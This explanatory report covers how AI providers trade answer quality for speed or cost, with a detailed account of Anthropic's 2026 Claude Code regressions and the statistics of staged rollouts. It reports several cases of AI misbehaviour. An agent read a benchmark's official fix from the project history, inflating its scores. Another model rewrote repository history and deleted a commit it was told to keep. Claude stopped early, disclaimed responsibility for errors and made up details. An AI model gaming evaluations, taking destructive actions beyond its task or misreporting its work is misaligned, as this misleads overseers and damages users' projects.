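# Staged Rollout and Disclosure of AI Product Changes That Trade Intelligence for Speed or Cost

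## How AI products trade answer quality against speed and cost

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell products built on large language models, which are programs that generate text. The quality of an answer depends on both the model and the amount of computation used to produce that answer. Because computation takes time and money, a company can make its product faster or cheaper to run without changing the model, for instance by shortening the time the model reasons before it answers. The answers may then get worse, while customers see the same product name and can only guess at what changed. Companies have two main ways to handle such changes responsibly. In a staged rollout, they give the change to a small share of users first and expand it only if the measured results remain acceptable. With disclosure, they tell users what they changed and how it may affect their answers.

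### One request, from the text box to the weights

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes what happens when a programmer types a request into Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software. The tool combines the programmer's message with the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider gives the model before the user's text), descriptions of the tools the model can call, the conversation so far and any files in use. It sends all of this in a single request to the API, the interface through which software reaches the model. These steps happen in the product layer, the software around the model.

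The provider's server splits the text into tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes and generates and that providers count to measure usage. It runs the tokens through the weights, billions of numbers fixed during training, to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The server picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes. The programmer's input doesn't alter the weights, but the provider can make changes at every stage that affect the answer the programmer gets.

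AI products trade answer quality against speed and cost mainly through reasoning effort, a setting (such as low, medium or high) that governs how much a model thinks and acts before it answers. "Thinking" here means working text that the model generates before the visible answer. If the user doesn't choose a level, the product uses its default. Hallie explains that effort also affects how many files the model reads, how often it checks its work and how much of a long task it does before returning to the user. In Hallie's illustration, the high-effort path uses about seven times as many tokens as the low-effort one. Anthropic trains the model to behave differently at each level, so the same weights are used at every level and the level is given to them as an input.

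Providers can also save time and money by shortening answers. They can ask the model to be brief in the system prompt, or they can cap the number of tokens at the API, which cuts off any response that reaches the limit. The cap includes reasoning tokens. OpenAI warns developers that a response can reach the cap before any visible text appears, in which case the customer pays for the reasoning and receives no answer.

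Providers can also save money in long conversations by dropping old material. The server has to process earlier text again on later turns unless it has kept the results from last time, so a shorter history makes each turn cheaper. But the model may then lose the reasons for what it did earlier. By default, OpenAI leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns on models older than GPT-5.6 but keeps it on GPT-5.6.

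A provider can also route a request to a different model. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), a paper on chip design, describes how GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a deeper one, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. Claude Code users can switch on a milder form of routing, in which the larger Opus model plans the work and the cheaper Sonnet model carries it out (Anthropic, *Model configuration*). Routing becomes model substitution when the provider answers with a different or cheaper model than the one it named.

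Finally, a provider can change the model's weights or the servers that run them. Quantization, for example, compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. The compressed model takes less memory and usually runs faster, but it has small rounding errors throughout. Those errors may hardly matter on one kind of task and worsen answers on another. The model's name and the user's request and settings stay the same.

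### What thinking longer buys, and what it costs

Each pass through a model's weights does a roughly fixed amount of computation, and some problems need more than a single pass provides. Thinking lets the model use many passes before it answers. Each token it generates becomes input for the next, so it can write down an intermediate result, build on it, test it and backtrack. The gains can be large even in small models. Qwen3 4B, an open model with four billion weights, scores 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with thinking on and 41.7 with it off, according to figures that Wei and colleagues collected.

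The user waits for all of those tokens, since each takes its own pass. Output costs roughly five times as much as input in the price structure that Anthropic explains in *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, because generating a token keeps the chip busy for much longer than reading one. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, although the customer never sees them. Subscriptions have usage limits, which cap use within a period such as five hours or a week. Higher effort uses up this allowance faster, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*.

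Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured both sides of this trade. They ran eight models (three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and four open-weight models) at different effort levels with the same tasks, prompts and surrounding software. They skipped the "max" level on the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it cost too much. Two of the four benchmarks consist of questions that the model answers in one go. The team used 30 competition mathematics problems from AIME 2026, attempted ten times each, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, attempted four times each. The other two benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. The team used 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 repairs to real software projects from SWE-Bench Pro. Each agent task ran only once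 per effort level, also because of cost.

For GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the three OpenAI models on most of these tests, Sun and colleagues report the following scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | none | low | medium | high | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
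| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

On the mathematics and science questions, low effort already gives this model most of the benefit of thinking, and higher settings add little. Smaller models continue to improve at higher effort. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, scores 75.7% at low effort and 94.7% at high effort on the same mathematics problems.

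Cost keeps rising with effort even when results don't improve. Sun and colleagues measured this on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, and found that mean cost reached as much as 42 times the cost at the lowest level. In a more typical case, GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the mean rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, partly because the agent made about twice as many calls to the model and each call reprocessed a longer history. Adding the user's waiting time, valued at the average American hourly wage of $33.54, raises the $1.24 to $4.62. This assumes the user sits idle, which many people do not, but it suggests that a provider who shortens thinking on easy tasks may be helping customers.

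### Lower effort is not always a loss

GPT-5.6-sol's Terminal-Bench total fell from 76 to 73 of 89 tasks when it went from high to xhigh, because it solved five new tasks but lost eight that it had solved at high. All eight models lost at least some Terminal-Bench tasks between their lowest and highest levels.

The eight-to-five split among those thirteen tasks may well be entirely noise, since a fair coin tossed thirteen times splits at least that unevenly more than half the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and checked their finding against another benchmark, DeepSWE, with four runs per task. Reversals persisted there (Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 90 to 85 solved tasks out of 113 between high and xhigh), but at rates comparable to chance. So the study does not establish that more effort makes a model worse at particular tasks, only that paying for the higher level does not guarantee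 success on a task the lower level would have solved. That still matters to a user with one task and one run.

Extra effort can also make results worse for reasons other than chance. On one Terminal-Bench task about removing secrets from a code repository, the open model GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort than at its lower setting, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the task required it to preserve. The lower-effort run passed. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* describes a related failure, in which the model can reach a correct answer, keep verifying it and then abandon it. Turning thinking off does not reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna could solve at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort, and running it with thinking off cost 4.58 times as much.

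The last two rows of the table show a different problem. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the files that the agent works on can include the project's history, which contains the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, xhigh's lead of 16 percentage points over low disappeared. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 44 tasks, but a company that relied on the original test would have greatly overstated how much its customers would lose from a lower setting.

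The name of an effort level is also a poor guide to answer quality across models. Anthropic calibrates the effort scale separately for each model, and it set the default to medium for Opus 5.5, down from high for the older Opus 5. In Anthropic's own tests of coding and knowledge work, the newer model did at least as well on medium effort as the older one did on high. A user who saw only the lower default would wrongly conclude that answers to such tasks had become worse. Determining whether a change helps or harms requires testing the particular model on particular tasks.

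### Why defaults matter more than options

Few users switch back after a provider lowers a default, even when the old level is still in the menu. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026, it announced the change inside the product and later added startup notices and a visible selector. Most users still stayed on the new default, as the company acknowledged in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Some may have liked the extra speed, but most probably had not weighed the alternatives, and Hallie advises users to keep the default for most tasks.

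Defaults can also raise the effort level. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it raised the default to xhigh for existing Claude Code users who had never set a level, according to its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. Defaults also apply to API developers who leave the effort field blank. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* reference page lists medium as the default for OpenAI models before GPT-5.1 and no reasoning as the default for GPT-5.1. A developer who upgraded to GPT-5.1 and still left the field blank would have turned reasoning off.

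Users also have difficulty noticing these tradeoffs. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, an economist's term for something whose worth the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. Users cannot tell from an answer whether less reasoning would have been enough or more would have improved it.

### Who gains from less thinking

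A provider's interest depends on how it charges. Under per-token billing, more thinking means more profit as long as the price per token exceeds the cost. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider can answer 70% of queries correctly at a cost of $0.25 per query or 90% at $1, and charges 25% above cost. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents, so low effort leaves the user $1.09 better off per query ($1.40 of value less a price of $0.31), while high effort leaves only $0.55. But the provider earns about 6 cents per query from low effort and 25 cents from high effort, so it chooses high effort, and the user stays because the only competitor offers an even worse deal. In experiments with open models, the researchers found such a market up to 19% inefficient, comparing the best achievable total welfare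 with what results when each provider maximizes its own profit.

A flat subscription reverses the provider's incentive. The monthly fee is fixed and every token costs money, so the provider gains by using fewer tokens, up to the point where disappointed customers cancel. Subscribers share some of this interest, since lower effort stretches their allowance and gets them answers sooner. A provider short of chips has reason to economize under either kind of billing, because time spent on one customer's request is time it cannot sell to another.

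None of this shows that any company has set a default for the sake of profit, but it does give subscribers reason to worry about getting too little thinking and API customers reason to worry about paying for too much. API customers also have reason to worry about substitution, since a provider that bills at the named model's price but runs a cheaper one keeps the difference. Claude Code serves both kinds of customer, and its default effort depends on the model, not the plan, so no single default can suit Anthropic's incentives for both.

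### What counts as a capability-affecting change

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) argues that an API customer buys a dated bundle that includes the model requested, the model served, the effort level or its omission, the output limit, the prompt and the price. A provider can alter the quality of the result through several of these terms. A capability-affecting change is therefore any change to weights, serving, routing, settings or instructions that measurably improves or worsens how well the product does users' tasks, whatever the motive. A regression is a change after which the product does worse on some task.

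Changing GPT-5.6-luna's default setting from high to low would clearly trade answer quality for speed or cost. The model's score on the AIME problems would fall by nineteen points, and offering other settings in a menu would not help users who never open it. Sending some requests to a smaller model under the larger one's name is also a clear case, provided the smaller model does measurably worse on those requests.

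Compressed weights are harder to classify when the loss is slight, because "measurably" depends on who measures and how much. Moon compared Claude Sonnet 5 with high effort requested explicitly and with the field left blank, which also means high according to Anthropic's documentation. Over 150 calls for each setting, accuracy was 92.7% with the explicit request and 91.3% without it. The test found no detectable difference, but it could not rule out a gain of up to 4.67 points from the explicit request. A test of that size would miss a two-point loss from quantization. Such a change should count if an adequate test would find the loss, since otherwise a provider could escape the definition by testing less.

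Safety routing is borderline for another reason. When a classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5 as related to cybersecurity, Claude Code reruns it on the older Opus 4.8, shows a notice and by default stays on that model until the user switches back. Anthropic says this happens frequently in offensive security work, often on the first request. If the company made the classifier stricter, average answer quality across all users would barely change, but a penetration tester could lose the better model for most of the working day. Measured on that person's tasks, the change would affect capability, even though its purpose is safety rather than savings.

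## What went wrong in Claude Code in March and April 2026

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code's product layer that gave many programmers worse results. The model's weights and the API stayed the same. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents. On April 23, Anthropic explained the changes in a postmortem, an engineering account of a failure and its causes, which ended with commitments about testing, staged rollout and disclosure.

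Anthropic gives these dates:

| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old thinking cleared after an idle hour, then on every later turn because of a bug | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

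### The lower default was no secret

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort in Claude Code to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and that it used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. It also made subscribers' allowances last longer. Anthropic switched the default to medium on March 4.

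A dialog inside the product explained the change and why Anthropic made it. Anthropic also listed the change first in that day's release notes, with the command for switching back. The notes survive in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. Most users still kept the new default, which Anthropic later called "the wrong tradeoff", so the failure was not simply a lack of disclosure.

The disclosure had gaps. The release note described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and did not mention the small loss Anthropic had measured. Some users missed the news. One programmer replied to Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads Claude Code, on the forum Hacker News. The programmer had learned of the lower default only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and estimated losing perhaps a day of work. Pro subscribers who used Cowork or the desktop version of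 Claude could not change the default at all, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the April 7 reversal restored high effort only for customers who use an API key or a cloud platform and for organizations on the Team and Enterprise plans. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it back on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with version 2.1.117, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. That was one version after the release in which Anthropic said it had resolved all three issues. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists the switch among that week's improvements. Many individual subscribers therefore seem to have stayed on medium effort for about two weeks after April 7, the date the postmortem gives for the reversal, unless they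 changed the setting themselves or moved to Opus 4.7, which came out on April 16 with a higher default.

### A bug that erased the model's reasoning

Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier thinking back to it with each request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's server caches its results for this history, but the cache expires after an hour without activity, and the server then has to reprocess the whole history when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Cherny, in which a user who returned to a session with 900,000 tokens of history could use up a significant share of the usage limit on a single message.

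On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce the processing needed when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to drop the old thinking once, then go back to sending the full reasoning history. Because of a bug, it dropped the thinking again on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. A message sent while the model was using a tool counted as a new turn, so the model lost even its reasoning about the current task. It kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it did, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

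The bug also made the server reprocess text it had already processed, because each request now differed from the one before and the stored results no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers reported using up their limits unusually fast, but it may be only part of the reason. On the same day, March 26, the company announced that use on weekday mornings, Pacific time, would count faster against the five-hour limit. VentureBeat reports that the company expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before.

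The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed thinking, happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and shipped the fix on April 10. It later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

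Anthropic says it wanted to reduce delays and the cost to users of resuming a session. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company mainly wanted to reduce its own costs. These motives are compatible, since processing fewer tokens serves both, and they are a less serious matter than the company's silence about the change.

Anthropic left the pruning out of its March 26 release notes and the fix out of its April 10 notes. The pruning would have affected users even if the code had worked as designed, because a programmer who returned from a long break would have resumed with a model that had lost its earlier reasoning.

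### Two word limits in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic worked to reduce this verbosity through training, product design and the system prompt. It added an instruction to the prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and shipped the limits with Opus 4.7 on April 16. The limits also applied to the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That day's release notes do not mention the limits.

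While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. It used a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limits on April 20. The drop may have occurred because a model does some of its reasoning in the text between tool calls.

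How much users lost is hard to judge because Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give the scores or explain whether 3% meant percentage points. It also blamed the limits "in combination with other prompt changes", which it did not list. InfoQ relays a Reddit user's report that the brevity instructions stayed in the prompt after April 20, but the user quotes a general request to be "short and concise", not the two numerical limits. That user's workaround improved the output, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but this is weak evidence because the workaround targeted five faults at once.

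### Why it looked like one vague decline

A programmer on a Team plan who finished every job in one sitting would have had lower effort from March 4 to April 7 but would not have encountered the pruning bug. A colleague who left sessions open during long meetings would have had both problems in early April, but only in the sessions that had gone stale. A Max subscriber on Opus 4.6 could still have been on medium effort when the word limits took effect. When people like these compared experiences online, their symptoms and starting dates did not match, and no single cause explained them all.

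Anthropic had the same difficulty. It began investigating reports in early March, but at first it could not tell them apart from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. It was also reasonable to doubt the reports. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised the possibility that people had got used to a tool that once seemed magical and were starting to notice its flaws. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release.

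Some of the most widely shared evidence was also weak. On April 12, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for fabricated answers, announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen by 15 percentage points and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be noise. The users who shared the result were right that something had gone wrong with Claude Code, but the result was not good evidence for it.

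### What Stella Laurenzo's analysis could show

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD. On April 2 Laurenzo filed a public report on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports for Claude Code. The report drew on 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains an analysis with the same figures and includes a note that Claude produced it from benvanik's own data.

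The central measure, the number of files the model read for each edit it made, fell from 6.6 between January 30 and February 12 to 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files that the model had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls. These figures come from records of behavior, so they don't depend on anyone's memory of how good the tool used to be.

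The analysis also estimates the length of the model's thinking from the signature on each thinking block, a string of characters that remains in the log even when the thinking does not. In 7,146 blocks where the log contained both, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the thinking. The estimated median length of thinking per block fell 67%, from about 2,200 characters in late January and early February to about 720 by late February.

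Another of its figures is much weaker evidence. The user had written a script that caught the model when it tried to stop early or disclaim responsibility for an error. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But the user built it in response to the bad behavior, so it could not have fired before it existed. The user also added each phrase it looked for after a particular incident, so it was tailored to the later period.

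The larger problem is timing. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The data end on April 1, so they cover less than a week of the pruning bug and none of the word limits. None of the three causes in the postmortem can explain a decline that began in February, although InfoQ writes that the symptoms align closely with them. Opus 4.6 also came out in February, so the comparison may partly be between two models. The user was also running more simultaneous sessions, up from 1–3 in February to 5–10 or more in early March. The analysis shows convincingly that the tool behaved differently in one demanding set of projects, but it cannot show which change was responsible or to what extent other users had the same experience.

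### Cherny's reply

Cherny thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. In early March, Claude Code had begun to hide the model's thinking from the interface. Cherny said this changed only the display, not the thinking itself, and saved time because the system no longer had to summarize the thinking. But the thinking also no longer appeared in the files on the user's computer, so a Claude model analyzing those files could wrongly conclude that Claude Code's model had stopped thinking.

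This is a fair warning about the March data, but it doesn't account for February. All of the thinking in the logs was visible until March 4, and the estimated 67% fall had already happened by then. Cherny had a different explanation for that period. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6 on February 9, letting the model decide how long to think instead of working within a fixed budget. He said that this and the lower default effort would have affected the depth of thinking, and that Anthropic had evaluated both changes carefully. The two sides therefore largely agreed that the model was thinking less, but disagreed about whether the work had suffered.

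Later in the same discussion, Cherny partly conceded that point too. A user who had set effort to high sent in several sessions, and Cherny read five transcripts. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, and had been correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was assigning too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off while Anthropic investigated. The user tried this and reported similarly poor results. Five transcripts from one person are not enough to establish a fourth cause, but this one would fit the February dates better than the three causes listed in Anthropic's postmortem, which does not mention the possibility.

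### The charge of poor transparency

By mid-April many users were accusing Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude to save computing power. Cherny answered one such accusation with "This is false" and pointed to the dialog and the release notes. On April 11 Thariq Shihipar, another Anthropic employee, denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. Axios reported on April 16 that Anthropic had answered questions about the complaints by pointing to a March 6 post by Cherny on how to change the effort setting.

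Users were still angry after the postmortem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes users who felt "gaslit" and writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but called the month's wait "crummy". Anthropic rejected the charge and told Nolan that it had documented the causes in full.

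The critics overstated their case about the lower default, which Anthropic announced twice on the first day. Their other complaints were better founded. Anthropic fixed the pruning bug on April 10 but did not explain it publicly until April 23. In between, its public answers still focused on effort settings and hidden thinking. The company may not yet have connected the bug to the wider complaints, but anyone who had struggled with Claude Code forgetting things in early April had good reason to feel dismissed. The acknowledgement about adaptive thinking was also hard to find, deep in a forum discussion where other participants objected that Anthropic had closed the GitHub issue.

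In the postmortem, Anthropic states, "We never intentionally degrade our models." The incident is consistent with this if "models" means the weights. But Anthropic intentionally chose a default that its tests had shown to be slightly less capable, because it thought the shorter waits were worth the loss. On that reading, the assurance doesn't cover the product layer, which subscribers use together with the model.

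Whether a shortage of chips influenced these decisions remains unknown. Anthropic told Axios that it did not, but acknowledged in its statement to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. The benvanik analysis gives little support to the popular theory that Anthropic cut thinking whenever its servers were busy. After March 8, the median estimate of thinking length was 589 characters during Pacific working hours and 485 in the evening and at night, although the estimates varied a great deal from hour to hour.

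### What Anthropic promised

The postmortem ends with these commitments:

- For any change that "could trade off against intelligence", Anthropic will add soak periods, a broader evaluation suite and gradual rollouts. A soak period is a fixed time during which a change runs under observation before the company widens it or declares it final.
- For every change to Claude Code's system prompt, it will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model and continue its ablations. It has also built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
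- It has added guidance for its developers so that changes meant for one model apply only to that model.
- A larger share of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code, instead of the version for testing new features.
- It will improve its automated code reviewer and ship the improved version to customers.
- It will explain product decisions and the reasoning behind them through @ClaudeDevs, an account on the social network X, and share the same updates on GitHub.

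Anthropic also reset usage limits for all subscribers on the day it published the postmortem.

The rule for system prompts is the firmest of these because it applies to every change, so nobody has to judge beforehand which changes are risky. It would have covered the word limits. But Anthropic has not specified which evaluations make up a "broad" suite or how large a drop would stop a release. It promised these tests for Claude Code and did not mention separate ones for Cowork.

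Soak periods and gradual rollouts apply only if someone first decides that a change could make the product less intelligent, and Anthropic has not said who decides or by what test. The lower default effort level would clearly have qualified, but the pruning might not have, since its designers regarded it as an efficiency improvement. Anthropic also gave no minimum length for a soak period. A few days might be plenty for a change that affects every request, but the pruning bug appeared only after an idle hour and then took more than a week to track down. Anthropic already knew in March that medium effort did slightly worse in its tests, and it shipped the change because it judged the loss acceptable. Without a stated limit on the loss, a slower rollout could have led to the same decision.

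The promise to explain decisions is even looser. Anthropic did not commit to announcing every change that affects capability, announcing changes before they take effect, or publishing the loss it has measured. In its March 4 notice, Anthropic praised medium effort and omitted the test results, and that notice would have met the new commitment.

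## Releasing a change in stages

Software companies used staged rollouts long before language models existed. The method works well for catching crashes, which show up within minutes. Slightly less intelligent answers don't cause crashes, so a staged rollout catches them only if the company compares the right sessions for long enough, using a measure that reflects quality.

### From the switch to the rollback

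To stage a rollout, a company ships the old and new behavior in the same software, along with a switch it controls from its servers that sets which one each user gets. It can then change the share of users who get each one without releasing a new version. In March 2026 a developer found such a switch inside Claude Code's program file. According to *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, the switch was named tengu_pewter_ledger, and Anthropic controlled it through GrowthBook, a platform for running experiments. It selected one of four versions of plan mode, in which Claude Code outlines its approach before writing code, and the versions showed users progressively less. The engineer behind the test said shorter plans were meant to make people hit their usage limits less often.

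The company then assigns users at random, which makes the rollout an A/B test. One common method turns each account's identifier into a number from 0 to 99 that is effectively random but stays the same throughout the experiment, and gives the new version to accounts whose number is 0. The two groups, called arms, should be alike in every way except the change, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change. A company that starts with volunteers or its own staff can't be sure of this, because those people may use the product differently from other users.

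Engineers call the first small share a canary. During this stage the company watches delays, errors, refusals and cost, and its software can switch back to the previous version automatically if any of them crosses a limit. The company should write down its stopping rule before results arrive, including how large a loss in quality would end the rollout. Otherwise it can easily decide afterwards that a disappointing figure was acceptable.

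If the figures hold up, the company extends the change to more traffic. The blog post *AI Feature Soak Windows* recommends going from 1% to 25% of traffic over one or two weeks, then to everyone, followed by a soak period of four to eight weeks. These durations are rules of thumb, but the long wait is justified because some failures are gradual. If the refusal rate rises by half a percentage point a week, the increase is hard to see from one week to the next, but after eight weeks the model refuses four more requests in every hundred.

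This schedule leaves the company with no users on the old version to compare against once the change reaches everyone. If success rates fall in week five, the cause could be the change, a new kind of customer or another release. The company can avoid this by keeping perhaps 1% of users on the old version until the soak period ends. It also helps to measure the soak period in relevant events instead of days. A soak period of several thousand stale sessions would have been a better safeguard against the pruning bug in Claude Code than a fixed number of days.

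A company can quickly roll back a change to a default setting by changing the setting back, but replacing a model's weights across a large service can take a day. Neither kind of rollback fixes the work users have already done with the worse version. For example, code written at a lower effort level stays in their projects.

### What can stand for intelligence

A provider knows how many tokens and seconds each request took, but it rarely knows whether the answer was good. When a change saves computation, the provider can therefore measure the savings precisely on the first day but has to infer the harm from what users do next, which biases the decision toward shipping.

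A provider should measure task success, and for a coding tool the obvious proxy is merged work, meaning changes that a team accepts into its main code, though this proxy is imprecise. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order shut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks developers who had used it in Claude Code worked mostly with the older Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard found that merge rates barely changed. Perhaps the older model was good enough for that work, or perhaps developers made up the difference with their own time. A provider testing a lower default would want to know which explanation was true, and a count of merges can't distinguish them.

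A second model can read the transcripts and judge whether each task succeeded. Anthropic already has a model sort Claude Code sessions by kind of work, and automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labeled as creating or modifying code. Those records don't show whether the new code was correct. Judging quality is harder, and the model's judgments also need to be checked. When METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had a model estimate how long tasks would have taken people without AI, it had only 34 known answers to check the estimates against.

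Retries, where a user asks for the same thing again, should rise when answers get worse. But they can rise because faster answers make it easier to try several versions, and they fall when frustrated users give up. Some apparent retries don't come from people. METR warns that messages written by a model can look the same in a transcript as messages typed by a person.

Programmers often undo an edit they dislike, so a provider can count reversals to detect bad edits. This count catches obvious mistakes but misses subtle bugs that surface weeks later. It also includes experiments that programmers always intended to throw away, and it makes a model that attempts less look better, since there is less to undo. Abandoned sessions are even harder to interpret, because the records look much the same whether the user got the answer and left, gave up, or took a break.

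For changes to reasoning effort, the model's behavior may be a more sensitive measure. Hallie tells users to raise the effort level if Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or stopped partway through a large edit. A provider could count those events in both arms, much as the benvanik analysis counted files read per edit. A better model might also read fewer files, so a drop in such a figure is a reason to check the transcripts before widening the rollout, not proof of a regression.

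### A fault in one session out of twenty

Suppose a coding tool handles a million sessions a day and completes the user's task in 60% of them. A new version has a fault that affects only 5% of sessions, such as those resumed after a long break, and lowers their success rate to 50%.

Average success falls by only half a point, from 60% to 59.5%. The number of sessions needed in each arm to detect a fall from one success rate, *p*, to another, *q*, is roughly

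7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The factor 7.84 corresponds to two conventional choices. The test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one of this size. The results are as follows:

| Sessions compared | Old version | New version | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 59.5% | about 150,000 |
| Affected only | 60% | 50% | about 384, found among some 7,700 |

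If each arm gets 1% of traffic, or 10,000 sessions a day, comparing all sessions takes about fifteen days, and comparing only the affected ones takes less than one. Averaging over all sessions makes the difference 20 times smaller, which means the comparison needs 400 times as many sessions, because the number needed grows with the square of that factor. Only one session in 20 is affected, so comparing just those sessions reduces the total that must be collected by a factor of 20. Doubling the canary to 2% would only halve the wait, so dividing sessions into the right segments matters more than making the rollout bigger.

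The company has to identify the same kind of session in both arms using a criterion that the change cannot influence. It can select sessions that users resumed after an hour, because the break comes before the new code does anything, but not sessions in which the model forgot something, because the change could affect whether that happens.

The company also has to think of the right segment to check. It can check many, but with 20 independent segments and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the error rate to 0.25% per segment reduces that chance to about 5% and raises the requirement to about 14,600 sessions per arm, which is still only about a tenth of 150,000. If sessions from the same account tend to succeed or fail together, the test needs more sessions. With ten sessions per account and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required number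 nearly doubles.

A small experiment by the software company Latitude suggests checking separately how a change affects users whose agents can't run tests. On a single bug, the effort level made a large difference when the agent could not run the project's tests and none when it could. One bug is weak evidence, but if the pattern is common, a provider whose users mostly have good tests could lower the default effort level, see almost no change in average results, and seriously harm the minority who have no tests.

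### Looking too often, and testing too much at once

People who run an experiment like to check it every day. If they stop at the first result that crosses the 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% with five equally spaced checks and about 19% with ten. A company can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. With five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% for each keeps the overall risk at 5%.

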